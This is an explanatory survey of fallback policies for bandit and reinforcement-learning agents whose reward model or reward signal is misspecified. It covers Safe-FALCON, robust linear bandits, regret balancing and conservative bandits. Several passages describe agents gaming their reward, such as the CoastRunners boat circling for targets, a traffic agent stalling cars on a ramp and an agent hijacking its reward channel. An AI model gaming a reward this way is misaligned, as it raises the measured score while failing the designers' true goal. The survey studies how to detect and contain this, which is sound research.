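# Safe fallback policies for learning agents with misspecified rewards

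## Misspecified rewards and fallback policies: the basic ideas

A learning agent is a program that chooses actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its later choices to collect more reward. This can go wrong if the agent predicts the reward badly or if the reward is given for the wrong thing. Researchers call both faults misspecification, which causes some confusion because a remedy for one can be useless against the other. One remedy is a fallback policy, a conservative course of action that takes effect when something signals a fault, such as handing control to an earlier version of the agent or to a human operator.

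### Policies, bandits and regret

A policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action, or to a probability for each action. "Drug A for patients under 60, drug B for the rest" is a policy.

The simplest learning problem is the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of a fixed set of options (the "arms") and sees a reward only for the one it picked. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, Foster and Rakhlin (2023) use the running example of a doctor who learns how a patient did on the treatment she gave, but not how that patient would have done on another.

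So the agent has to explore, which means trying options of uncertain value and giving up some reward now to make better choices later. Foster and Rakhlin use two options to show what can go wrong without exploration. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 three times in four and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.75. Suppose an agent tries each option once and from then on takes whichever has the better average so far. It has a one-in-four chance of getting 0 from the better option on the first try, and if it does, it never tries that option again.

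This loss is called regret, and it equals the reward the best available policy would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. If option a gives an average reward of μ(a) and μ* is the highest of these averages, regret after T rounds is Tμ* − (μ(a₁) + … + μ(a_T)). The stuck agent loses 0.25 per round, or about 250 after 1,000 rounds, and its regret keeps growing linearly. Theorists want regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

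A confidence bound is a limit, computed from data, that holds for an unknown quantity with a stated probability. For rewards between 0 and 1, one such bound puts the true average reward of an option tried n times within √(2 log(2T²A/δ)/n) of its observed average. This holds for all A options and all T rounds at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The width depends mainly on n, and quadrupling n halves it. Many bandit algorithms explore by picking the option with the highest upper bound, because it could still turn out to be the best. Fallback schemes rely more on the lower bound, a cautious estimate of an option's value that allows for the possibility that the draws so far were lucky.

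In a contextual bandit, the agent gets some information before each choice. The doctor reads the patient's history, then picks a treatment, and regret compares her with the best policy rather than the best single treatment. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the action also affects which situation, or state, comes next. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, describe about the smallest possible MDP. Its start state has two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. Exploration gets much harder once actions affect later states. Foster and Rakhlin's example is a chain of H steps with two actions at each, where one action advances, the other ends the attempt, and the only reward is at the end. An agent that explores at random needs on the order of 2^H attempts to find that reward, or about a million for 20 steps.

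### A bad prediction of a sound reward

A doctor may never see the same patient history twice, so an agent in her place fits a model that predicts reward from context and action. The usual guarantees assume "realizability", meaning that some model in the agent's class correctly predicts the average reward. Reward-model misspecification occurs when this assumption fails. The observed reward is sound, but no model in the class correctly predicts its average.

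Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, give an example that can be worked by hand. The context is a number x drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Arm 1 has an average reward of 1 when x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Arm 2 has an average reward of 0.5 for every x. The best policy chooses arm 1 when x is above 0.5 and arm 2 otherwise, which gives an average reward of 0.75 per round.

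Now suppose the agent can only fit straight lines. With evenly spread data, the best line for arm 1 is 1.5x − 0.25. This line is wrong almost everywhere, but it crosses 0.5 at x = 0.5, so the policy based on it is optimal. An agent that follows this policy sees arm 1's reward only in contexts above 0.5, where it is always about 1, so the next line it fits is nearly flat at 1. It then plays arm 1 everywhere, and average reward falls towards 0.5. Playing arm 1 everywhere spreads the data out again, so the agent returns to the good line and the cycle repeats. Real algorithms keep some randomness in their choices, so their fits are less extreme. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran 50 simulations of FALCON+, an algorithm whose guarantees assume realizability, and saw this swing between very good and very bad stretches. Average regret fell at first and then rose.

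*Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2025) reports that many contextual bandits use misspecified reward models in practice, partly because the process that generates the reward is rarely known. It also reports that LinUCB, a standard method based on upper confidence bounds, may never settle on a policy when the reward model is misspecified.

### A reward that pays for the wrong thing

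In reward-signal misspecification, the observed reward differs from the true reward, which is what the designer wants maximised. OpenAI's post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the point of the game is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. The score, however, goes up when the boat hits targets along the route, and OpenAI had assumed that a high score would go with a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

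DeepMind (2020) described this case as a failure of reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for progress along the way as well as for the final result. The added rewards changed which policy was optimal, and the new optimal policy was to go in circles. Nothing here suggests that the agent predicted its reward badly.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) defines this problem formally. Each state has a true reward and an observed reward, and a "corruption function" that can vary by state maps the true reward to the observed one. In the boat race, the two rewards agree on most trajectories, but in the loop the observed reward is high and the true reward is zero. The same definition covers a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reads the maximum, and an agent that hijacks its own reward channel.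 Everitt and colleagues measure regret in true reward, so an agent can have high regret even when every reward it observes is high.

People train on misspecified rewards mostly because the true reward is hard to measure. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) give the example of a recommender system that should serve its users' well-being, but whose engineers use clicks or watch time instead. They sort such proxies by how they go wrong. A proxy may include the right quantities but weight them wrongly, use a different quantity to capture the same idea, or measure the right quantity in too few places, as when a city monitors speeds only on highways and pushes congestion onto local streets. In one of their simulations, the proxy was average speed instead of average commute time. Larger models learned to stop a car on the ramp so that it never merged. Cars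 already on the highway no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose, but the average commute also got longer because the cars on the ramp were stuck.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lists two sources of proxy rewards: hand-written objectives, and functions inferred from human feedback, which can be noisy or inconsistent. Many practitioners call such an inferred function a "reward model", a term that can mislead here. If the agent trains on the function's output as its reward, the function's errors are errors in the signal, so they belong with the boat race and not with the straight lines.

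The distinction determines whether the reward an agent collects is good evidence of how well it is doing. If only the agent's predictions are bad, the collected reward is still a fair measure of performance, and a shortfall will eventually show. If the reward signal is bad, the collected reward can't reveal the error, because a quite different true reward could have produced the same readings. An agent can have both problems at once.

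Mechergui and Sreedharan doubt that "true reward" is always the right notion. In their two-switch problem, suppose the supervisor confuses the switch that leads to the safe state with the one that leads to the unsafe state. Any reward she would accept as correct then sends the agent to the unsafe state. They therefore call a reward misspecified when some optimal policy for it violates the user's expectations about which states the agent will visit. But their example seems to depend on rewarding the press of a switch. A reward for reaching the safe state would work despite her confusion. When the designer can name the outcome she wants, the notion of a true reward seems harmless.

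### Three options

A small bandit makes the second fault concrete. Each option has a fixed observed reward and a fixed true reward per round:

| Option | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Honest improvement | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Exploit | 0.9 | 0.1 |

An agent that ranks options by observed reward picks the exploit. More exploration or tighter confidence bounds would not help, because its estimates of the observed rewards (0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) are all correct. Better learning only leads it to the exploit sooner. Over 1,000 rounds, it collects an observed reward of 900 but a true reward of 100. The honest improvement would have earned a true reward of 700, so the agent's regret in true reward is 600.

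Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the observed reward while lowering the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if increasing the expected proxy reward can never decrease the expected true reward. Almost no proxy meets this condition. They proved that, over the set of all randomised policies, two reward functions can meet it only if one of them is constant.

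That makes almost any proxy "hackable", so the label gives little help in deciding when to intervene. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a more usable threshold, counting reward hacking only when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a base policy. The exploit qualifies because it earns 0.1, compared with the base policy's 0.5. An agent whose true reward had fallen from 0.7 to 0.6 would still be doing better than the base policy, so it would not qualify. This threshold seems better for deciding when to fall back, because reverting that agent to the base policy would lower its true reward to 0.5. The definition also allows proxy and true reward to diverge in places the base policy rarely or never visits. An agent that had only played the first two options would have found that the two rewards agreed perfectly.

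### What a fallback scheme consists of

The designer of a fallback scheme has to choose the evidence to monitor, the trigger for intervening, the fallback policy that takes over, and the rule for returning control to the learner.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues' algorithm, Safe-FALCON, is a clear example. It uses the running total of reward as evidence, and triggers the fallback when that total drops below a lower bound on what the agent should have earned by then if misspecification were doing no damage. The fallback is whichever of the agent's earlier action rules has the highest lower confidence bound on average reward, and control never returns to the learner.

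*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a company, Zonlex, whose manager wants to experiment with the content of its website but can't afford to be more than 10 percent below its current revenue at any point. Before each experiment, the algorithm uses lower confidence bounds to check whether total reward would stay above 90 percent of what the existing page would have earned. If the bounds are too low to establish this, it shows the existing page. Rounds on the existing page increase the margin above 90 percent, and experiments resume once that margin is large enough.

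The return rule is important and easy to overlook. A permanent switch is simple and stops the damage, but it also freezes the agent's learning at that point. Krishnamurthy and colleagues name learning after the switch as a direction for future work. A scheme that returns control quickly lets the agent keep learning, but there needs to be some reason to think the fault won't recur.

Triggers differ mainly in what they react to. A regret-based trigger, such as Safe-FALCON's, fires when the agent's collected reward falls below what it would have collected with a correct model. Computing that amount exactly requires knowing the best policy, so in practice the trigger uses a confidence bound instead. It can fire only after the agent has lost some reward.

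A safety-based trigger fires when predicted harm, novelty or a constraint value crosses a limit, normally before the agent acts. In one of Pan and colleagues' simulations, an agent sets a diabetic patient's insulin dose every five minutes. A designer could add a rule that switches to a standard dosing schedule whenever a model predicts that the proposed dose would push blood glucose below a fixed level. This trigger would fire before the patient came to any harm, and it would not depend on the reward. It would require someone to define harm in advance and a model that can predict it.

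Zonlex's 10 percent rule is a baseline constraint, which requires total reward to stay above a fixed fraction of what a known policy would have earned. It sets its limit in terms of reward, as a regret-based trigger does, but checks that limit before each action, as a safety-based trigger does.

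## Regret-based triggers: reverting when collected reward falls short

Krishnamurthy and colleagues designed Safe-FALCON for learners like the one in the straight-line example, where arm 1 gives a reward of 1 when the context x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, while arm 2 always gives 0.5. Regret in that example goes up and down because following the best policy skews the data for the next fit. The long-run rise also happens because the learner grows more confident as its data accumulate, even though its model is wrong.

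### Why more data makes the learner worse

Safe-FALCON modifies FALCON+, an algorithm that runs in epochs, each with twice as many rounds as the last. At the start of each epoch, FALCON+ fits a model to the previous epoch's data and uses it until the epoch ends. A parameter γ controls how closely the algorithm's choices follow the model's predictions, and it increases with each epoch on the assumption that a model fitted to more data is more reliable.

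In the simulation, γ was small for about the first seven epochs, so the algorithm chose arms almost at random and its lines stayed close to the good one. By epoch 8 it followed the good policy nearly all the time, and the cycle began, with a bad line in epoch 9 and a good one again in epoch 10. By then γ was larger still, so each good epoch left even fewer observations of arm 1 at low x to correct the next line, and average regret rose.

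Longer epochs reduce the error from having too little data, but not the error from fitting a line to a step function. FALCON+ sets γ as if too little data were the only source of error. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that a learner with a wrong model must limit how far it exploits that model.

### How Safe-FALCON works

Safe-FALCON keeps the doubling epochs and the way of choosing arms, and adds a test and a fallback. Suppose there are K arms, and in epoch m the fitted model f̂ predicts the highest reward for arm â in context x. Every other arm a gets the probability

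p(a|x) = 1 / (K + γ·(f̂(x,â) − f̂(x,a)))

and â gets whatever probability is left. With two arms and a predicted gap of 0.3, the arm that looks worse gets a probability of 1/5 when γ is 10 and 1/32 when γ is 100.

The algorithm sets γ = √(K/8ξ). The designer has to supply ξ, the "estimation rate", which is a bound on the extra squared prediction error from limited data. For simple models, ξ is roughly inversely proportional to the number of observations, so four times the data gives about twice the γ.

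At the end of each epoch, Safe-FALCON computes a lower bound on the average reward of the rule it has just used. If the epoch had n rounds and a mean reward of r̄, the bound is

r̄ − √(ln(m²/δ)/2n)

where δ is the confidence parameter, the chance of error that the designer will accept. If the first epoch ends at round 2, epoch 12 has 2,048 rounds. Take a mean reward of 0.74 and δ = 0.05. Then ln(144/0.05) is about 7.97, dividing by 4,096 gives 0.0019, and the square root of that is 0.044. The lower bound is therefore about 0.70. (The proof uses δ/13 in place of δ, which gives 0.69.) This calculation uses only collected rewards and none of the model's predictions, so it holds even when the model is badly wrong.

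Let l be the highest of these lower bounds so far. Some past rule earns at least l per round on average, so the best policy must as well. The test compares the total reward after t rounds with

L = t·l − τ₁ − √(2t·ln((m + log₂τ₁)³/δ′)) − 20.3√K·Σ√ξ

where τ₁ is the length of the first epoch, δ′ is δ/13, and the sum runs over the rounds after the early ones. Each subtraction covers an innocent reason for a low total. The first epoch might have earned nothing, the draws might have been unlucky, and a learner with a correct model would still have lost some reward while it was learning.

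The algorithm runs the test after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds of each epoch, and again at the end of the epoch. If the total is below L, it stops fitting models and permanently returns to the rule from the past epoch with the highest lower bound. That rule is the full set of probabilities the algorithm used in that epoch, including any exploration.

Safe-FALCON thus uses the learner's own record as the standard of comparison. Unlike a baseline constraint, it doesn't guarantee that the learner will stay close to a policy the designer already trusts. It also cannot detect a wrong reward signal, because an exploit that inflates the observed reward also inflates l.

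### Why the guarantee holds

The proof uses a measure of how wrong the model class is. For each rule for choosing arms, the best model in the class is the one with the smallest mean squared error on unlimited data collected with that rule. B is the largest value of this smallest error over all the rules that the class can express. Its square root, √B, is the average misspecification error. In the straight-line example, the worst rule plays arm 1 in every context. The best line then has a mean squared error of 1/16, so √B is 0.25.

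Early on, the error from limited data, ξ, is larger than the error from the wrong model, B. The total error is then at most 2ξ, and the analysis of FALCON+ under a correct model still applies with slightly different constants. The last epoch in which ξ is larger than B is m*. Through the end of epoch m* + 1, regret stays within the amount that L allows for, so with high probability the test does not fire. Around this point the two errors are similar in size, and the rule in use loses only about √(KB) per round compared with the best policy, with a lower bound that is almost as good.

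After epoch m* + 1, the model error dominates and the learner's choices may be arbitrary. If the test keeps passing, the total reward is above L, which now contains a value of l close to the best possible average, so regret can't be large. If the test fails, the algorithm returns to the rule with the highest lower bound, and that bound is at least as high as the one from epoch m* + 1. The loss per round therefore stays at around √(KB) in both cases, and the designer doesn't need to know m* or B. Spacing out the tests does little harm because the gap between tests at most doubles the time spent in an epoch.

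Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that, with probability at least 1 − δ, regret after T rounds is at most of order

√(KB)·T + √K·Σ√ξ

The first term is the added loss from misspecification. It grows in proportion to T, so the average loss per round may never go to zero. The second term is the usual loss incurred while learning.

They also prove that no method of this type can do better in general. In their two-arm example, arm 1 pays 1 in half of the contexts, arm 2 pays 1 in the other half, and each pays nothing elsewhere. The model class ignores context, so its best prediction for either arm is 0.5, and B is 1/4. The best policy earns 1 per round, but a learner that chooses arms through this model class can't use the context and earns 0.5. With K arms, the loss per round is √((K−1)B), which is at least √(KB/2). The result covers any algorithm that mostly picks its actions by rules the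 model class can express, including greedy methods and Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible model at random and acts on it.

Reverting can limit the damage from a wrong model, but the remaining loss comes from the model class. A richer class would reduce B but increase ξ, so the learner would need more data and have to explore for longer.

### The simulation and the proved constant

Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran Safe-FALCON 50 times on the straight-line example. They added a second test that compares the average reward within the current epoch with a similar lower limit. The algorithm detected misspecification some time after epoch 12 and went back to an earlier rule. Regret per round then stayed constant in each run, without the late rise seen with FALCON+. This is one synthetic problem, chosen because FALCON+ fails on it, so the result shows that the mechanism can work but is little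 evidence of how often it would help.

It's also doubtful that the simulation used the test as the theorem states it. With two arms, 20.3√K is about 28.7. Appendix D of the paper sets ξ to a quantile of a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, divided by n, which equals 2·ln(1/ζ)/n for an error probability ζ. With δ = 0.05, the allowance for learning in epoch 13, where n is 2,048, is about 2.9 per round. The best policy in this example earns 0.75, so the test would fire only if average reward fell below about −2, but even choosing the wrong arm every time would earn 0.25.

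Under the same assumptions, the within-epoch test would not detect a drop from 0.75 to 0.5 until about epoch 21, after more than a million rounds. Appendix D does not give the test's constant or the value of δ. If detection came soon after epoch 12, as the description suggests, the simulation must have used a constant much smaller than 20.3. The simulation's γ also seems to have differed from the printed formula, which would have left the algorithm choosing almost at random in epoch 8, when FALCON+ had nearly stopped exploring.

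The guarantee is loose for the same reason. With the proof's constants written out, the bound on the fallback's loss per round is 20.3√(KB) + √(2B), which is about 7.5 in this example, even though no policy can lose more than 1 per round. With two arms, the bound guarantees a loss below 0.1 per round only if √B is under about 0.003. The simulation also adds Gaussian noise with a variance of 1, whereas the theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1.

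None of this makes the design bad, since constants in such proofs are usually far from tight and the theorem is mainly about how regret grows with K, B and T. But a designer who copied the formula would have a trigger that almost never fires. If they reduced the constant until it fired in time, the proof that it rarely fires by mistake would no longer apply. It is probably best to set the constant by simulation, using both problems where the model is correct and problems where it isn't.

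### The cost of a permanent switch

After the switch, regret grows linearly for as long as the system runs. Suppose the rule that Safe-FALCON returns to still picks the worse arm in 5 percent of rounds. In the straight-line example, each such choice adds 0.5 to the regret, so regret grows by 0.025 per round, or 25,000 over a million rounds. This exploration was reasonable at the time of the switch because it provided useful information, but the algorithm continues it afterwards without using the information.

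A false alarm is worse, because a learner with a correct model would have reduced its average regret towards zero, and a permanent switch ends that improvement. The guarantee limits the probability of a false alarm to δ, but only while contexts and rewards come from a fixed distribution. If a doctor's clinic starts to receive sicker patients, average outcomes fall even though her model is as good as before. A test on total reward could then trigger the switch and tie her to a rule from before the change.

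One reason to make the switch permanent is that it doesn't repair the model class, so a learner that regained control on the same terms would start the same cycle again. Returning control makes sense only if something else has changed, such as the set of models or the limit on γ. Otherwise, the switch may be most useful as an alarm that also keeps the system's performance acceptable while its designers look for a better model.

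### Testing the model before relying on it

A designer could also test the model at the start, before relying on it. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) takes this approach for problems with very many arms. Each of N arms has d known features, and a linear model predicts an arm's reward as a weighted sum of its features. If the model is right, what the agent learns from one arm applies to all the others. OFUL, a standard linear algorithm, then has regret of order d√T over T rounds, while UCB, which learns about every arm separately, has regret of order √(NT). In news recommendation, d may be in the hundreds and N a hundred or a thousand times larger.

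Any algorithm that achieves regret of order d√T on every linear problem provably suffers linear regret on some problem where just one arm departs from the linear model. This is because, on a linear problem with about √T arms, low regret allows only about √T plays of inferior arms, so the algorithm plays at least one of them only a few times. If that arm's true reward is raised until it is the best of all, the algorithm still plays it too rarely to change its behaviour much, and so misses the best arm in almost every round.

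This result matters for every trigger that relies on collected reward. The agent in the proof collects exactly the reward that a correct linear model would predict, and its regret comes entirely from an arm it has almost never tried, so no test on its total reward could reveal the loss. Safe-FALCON is consistent with the theorem because its guarantee allows a linear overhead.

Ghosh and colleagues therefore restricted themselves to deviations that affect most arms. Their algorithm, Robust Linear Bandit (RLB), works like this:

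1. It plays d + 1 arms k times each.
2. It fits the linear model to d of these arms and computes an interval for the reward of the remaining one.
3. It computes a second interval for that arm from the arm's own observed rewards.
4. If the intervals overlap, it plays OFUL for all remaining rounds. If they don't, it falls back to UCB.

With 1,000 arms and 20 features, the test checks 21 arms. If only one arm deviates, the test would include it about 2 percent of the time, so the method needs deviations to be widespread.

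To test RLB on real data, Ghosh and colleagues grouped records from a Yahoo ranking dataset into 500 clusters, treated each cluster as an arm, and used 50 features. A linear fit had an average error of 0.15, compared with an average reward of 1.13. With k = 70, RLB correctly chose UCB, but only after 3,570 rounds of sampling with high regret. With k = 10, the sampling took 510 rounds, but the intervals were too wide to separate, and RLB played OFUL with high regret for the rest of the run. RLB's decision is as permanent as Safe-FALCON's and comes much earlier, so a mistake in a short test affects the whole run.

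RLB has a better fallback, though. It switches to UCB, which keeps learning and needs no linear model, so its average regret still goes to zero, but it has to learn about each of the N arms separately. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) calls this a favourable case because it depends on being able to test for linearity at all. That paper also cites a later elimination algorithm with regret of order d√T + ε√d·T, where ε measures the deviation from linearity. That algorithm's regret rises gradually with ε instead of depending on the outcome of one test.

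### Running several learners at once

Regret balancing avoids the single early decision by keeping several learners running. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pacchiano and Phan (2020), in *Regret Balancing for Bandit and RL Model Selection*, proposed estimating each learner's regret and allocating rounds to keep the estimates similar. Their method needs an upper bound on the best learner's regret, which designers rarely have.

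*Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL* (Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues, 2020) relaxed this requirement. Each learner has a claimed limit on its regret, which may be false. In every round the algorithm plays the learner with the lowest claimed regret so far, which keeps the claims roughly equal. It then checks whether the claims are compatible with the rewards.

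Suppose learner A uses a simple model and has a claimed regret of at most 5√n after n plays, while learner B uses a richer model and has a claimed regret of at most 15√n. A's claimed regret reaches 500 after 10,000 plays, and B's after about 1,111. Say A has then averaged a reward of 0.50 per play, with a margin of 0.02 for luck. If A's claim is true, it has lost at most 500/10,000 = 0.05 per play, so the best policy can't average more than 0.50 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.57. B has averaged 0.68 with a margin of 0.06, so the best policy must average at least 0.62. This lower limit exceeds 0.57 and doesn't depend on B's claim, so A's claim must be false, and the algorithm permanently drops A.

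This regret-based trigger compares a learner's reward with that of another learner running at the same time, so it can catch a learner that has performed badly from the start and has no better past to compare with. Learning continues after the trigger fires because the remaining learners keep updating.

The algorithm loses reward to bad learners before it drops them. A learner that falsely claims low regret gets more than its share of rounds, as A did. For claims of the form d·C·√n, where d reflects the size of the model, total regret is of order (M + d√W) times the best true claim. Here M is the number of learners, W is the number with false claims, and d is the value for the best learner whose claim is true. With five learners, three of them with false claims, and d = 10, this factor is about 22. Over a long run, it falls to about M if the bad learners' regret grows linearly.

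The guarantee holds only if at least one claim is true. When the size of the model error is unknown, Pacchiano and colleagues meet this condition by running copies of one algorithm, each built for a different guess at the error. The largest guess gives a claim so weak that it must be true. The number of copies grows only with the logarithm of T, and eight are enough for a million rounds and ten features. Krishnamurthy and colleagues designed Safe-FALCON with such schemes in mind. It needs only one learner and avoids an extra factor of about √(log T) in regret.

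The basic version of the test shares Safe-FALCON's weakness when conditions change. A learner that happens to play during a run of difficult contexts will have a low average reward even if it chooses well. Pacchiano and colleagues addressed this by choosing learners at random and comparing bounds on the best policy's value over all rounds played so far. *Best of Both Worlds Model Selection* (2022) extends regret balancing to adversarial rewards, which need not come from any fixed distribution.

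### When a wrong model does no harm

A model can be badly wrong about rewards and still rank the best action highest. Banerjee and Gopalan (2026), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, identify conditions under which standard algorithms have sublinear regret however large the model's error is. In such cases a fallback would only interfere with learning.

Their example has two arms with true average rewards of 20 and 3. The model predicts each arm's reward by multiplying a single unknown number θ by a known feature, which is 3 for arm 1 and 1 for arm 2. Fitting arm 1 exactly requires a θ of about 6.7, and fitting arm 2 requires 3. Whatever the mix of data, the least-squares fit is a weighted average of these two values, so θ is positive. The predicted reward for arm 1 is therefore three times that for arm 2, and the agent always correctly picks arm 1.

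The same reasoning works for true rewards of 20 and 18, where θ lies between 6.7 and 18. The model's smallest possible error here is 8.5, although the arms' rewards differ by only 2. Earlier positive results required the model's error on an arm to be small compared with the reward lost by choosing that arm, so they don't cover this case.

Banerjee and Gopalan generalised this to models with d unknown parameters. If the model ranks the truly best arm first whenever it is fitted exactly to d arms with linearly independent features, it does so for every possible mix of data. Under this condition they proved regret of order √T for ε-greedy, which usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally a random one, and for LinUCB, provided the true rewards are not on the boundary of the condition. They extended the result to contextual bandits with finitely many contexts, where the model has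 to rank the best arm first in every context.

The straight-line example fails this stricter requirement because the flat line fitted to skewed data ranks arm 1 first in every context. The size of the model's error matters less here than whether the agent's choices can produce data that change the ranking.

Checking the condition requires the true rewards, so a designer can't use it to rule out the need for a fallback in advance, but it does help in choosing a trigger. With true rewards of 20 and 18, RLB would use arm 1 to predict a reward of 6.7 for arm 2, observe 18, and abandon a model that was choosing perfectly. A trigger based on lost reward would not fire, because the agent loses nothing.

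If the rewards are swapped, so that arm 1 yields 18 and arm 2 yields 20, the fitted θ is still positive and LinUCB still always picks arm 1. It now earns 2 less per round than it would from arm 2. Its reward never falls, so comparing that reward with its own past rewards would not reveal the fault. RLB would reject the linear model, this time correctly. Regret balancing would also find the fault if one of the other learners were plain UCB, because that learner would try arm 2 and collect 20.

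## Baseline constraints: limiting exploration by a known policy's reward

Safe-FALCON has to learn the policy it falls back to, and it reverts only after the learner has lost reward. Often a trusted policy exists before learning starts. A hospital has a standard treatment, and Zonlex, the fictional company that can't afford to lose more than 10 percent of its revenue, has the website it already runs. The designer can then set a minimum reward in advance and let the learner explore only as far as that minimum allows.

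### The reserve

Let arm 0 be the baseline, with average reward μ₀, and let α be the share of the baseline's reward that the designer is willing to lose. Wu and colleagues require that, at every round t,

μ(a₁) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α)·μ₀·t

The learner's budget is the left side minus the right side. Playing the baseline adds αμ₀ to the budget. Playing an arm with average reward μ changes it by μ − (1 − α)μ₀, which is negative when μ is less than (1 − α)μ₀.

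Suppose the baseline earns μ₀ = 0.5 per round and α is 0.1, so the floor rises by 0.45 per round. Each baseline round adds 0.05 to the reserve, and an exploratory round that earns nothing removes 0.45, so it takes nine baseline rounds to offset one such exploratory round. After all ten, the total is 4.5, exactly 90 percent of the 5 that the baseline alone would have earned. In general, each worst-case exploratory round requires (1 − α)/α baseline rounds, so a designer who accepts only a 1 percent loss needs 99. This works because the worst possible reward is zero; no reserve could cover an action with unlimited losses.

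The learner doesn't know the arms' true averages, so it can't compute its reserve exactly. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, uses a cautious estimate. In each round:

1. It picks the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, as ordinary UCB would.
2. It adds up the lower confidence bounds of all the arms it has played, once per play, and the lower bound of the arm it is considering. It then subtracts (1 − α)μ₀t.
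3. If the result is at least zero, it plays the arm. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

The confidence bounds hold for all arms and rounds at once with probability at least 1 − δ, and the constraint is satisfied whenever they hold.

Step 2 revalues past plays as the bounds tighten, so a good arm reduces the reserve only temporarily. Take an arm with an average reward of 0.6 and a noise variance of 1, in a problem with four alternatives and δ = 0.0001, and suppose its observed average always equals the true one. With the simplest confidence bound in the paper, every play counts as zero until the arm has been played about 140 times. The arm's total drain on the reserve peaks at about 101 after roughly 800 plays, which takes about 2,000 baseline rounds to cover. After about 3,100 plays, the lower bound passes 0.45 and the total drain is back to zero. Wu and colleagues give a tighter bound that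 should shorten this recovery.

### What the constraint costs

With K alternatives and n rounds, Conservative UCB has regret of order

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀)

where L is a logarithmic factor. UCB would incur the first term anyway. The second is the price of the constraint, and it grows only logarithmically with n.

A simpler scheme, BudgetFirst, plays the baseline until its reserve covers the worst regret UCB might have, and then runs UCB. This multiplies UCB's regret by about 1/(αμ₀), instead of adding a term to it as Conservative UCB does. With four alternatives, a million rounds and the values above, and leaving out constants and logarithms, UCB's regret is 2,000, BudgetFirst's is 40,000 and Conservative UCB's is 2,080. Conservative UCB adds even less regret when the baseline is close to the best arm and the alternatives are clearly worse, because the learner rules them out quickly and loses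 little in its baseline rounds.

No algorithm can do much better. Wu and colleagues proved that, on some problem, any algorithm satisfying the constraint has regret of at least the order of K/(αμ₀) or √(Kn), whichever is larger, even if the constraint applies only at the last round. The timing of the constraint still made a difference in their simulations, where Unbalanced MOSS, an algorithm that has to meet the constraint only at the end, had low total regret but broke the constraint in early rounds. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) considers a manager who checks performance every few days, and proves that the constraint affects regret less as the checks become rarer. A designer who needs to meet the constraint only once a month may therefore have little reason to enforce it every minute.

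The constraint also applies to the average rewards of the chosen arms, so a company can satisfy it and still earn too little in an unlucky week. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) instead constrains the reward the learner actually receives, and assumes a baseline with a known, constant reward. Wu and colleagues do something similar for adversarial rewards, which have no fixed averages. Their constraint adds regret of order KL²/(αμ₀)². When αμ₀ = 0.05, squaring 1/(αμ₀) raises that factor from 20 to 400, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid the increase.

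If the designer doesn't know the baseline's reward, μ₀, the algorithm can learn it, using an upper bound wherever a higher value would make the check stricter. Regret stays of the same order, and the simulations showed only a small difference.

### Baselines that respond to context

A baseline can vary with context, as a doctor's standard practice varies with the patient. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) allow the baseline to be any policy that picks an action in each context, rather than a single arm. They assume that a linear reward model is correct. Their algorithm, CLUCB, maintains a set of weights for that model that contains the true weights with high probability. It finds the action that looks best under the most favourable weights in the set, and plays it only if total reward would stay above the floor under the least favourable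 ones. Otherwise it follows the baseline.

CLUCB requires the designer to know the baseline's average reward in each context, and that reward must never fall below some positive level r. Kazerouni and colleagues argue that a company usually has enough records of its current strategy to estimate it well. They also give a second version, CLUCB2, which learns the baseline's reward and compares a pessimistic estimate of its own performance with an optimistic estimate of the baseline's.

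CLUCB falls back only a finite number of times, however long it runs. Ignoring logarithms, the limit is proportional to d²/(αr(αr + Δ)), where d is the number of features and Δ is the smallest gap between the baseline and the best action. With α = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the factor multiplying d² is 400 if Δ is zero and 80 if Δ is 0.2. A worse baseline is played in fewer rounds because good actions build up the reserve faster when the floor is low.

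But the limit is very loose. With four features and unit noise, the constant in the proof allows more than 700,000 baseline rounds, even before the logarithmic factor. Kazerouni and colleagues simulated 100 actions with four features for 40,000 rounds, using the tenth-best action as the baseline, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. CLUCB's regret per round began to approach that of the unconstrained algorithm well before the 40,000 rounds were over. CLUCB satisfied the constraint throughout the first 1,000 rounds, while the unconstrained algorithm broke it in many of them, especially for small α.

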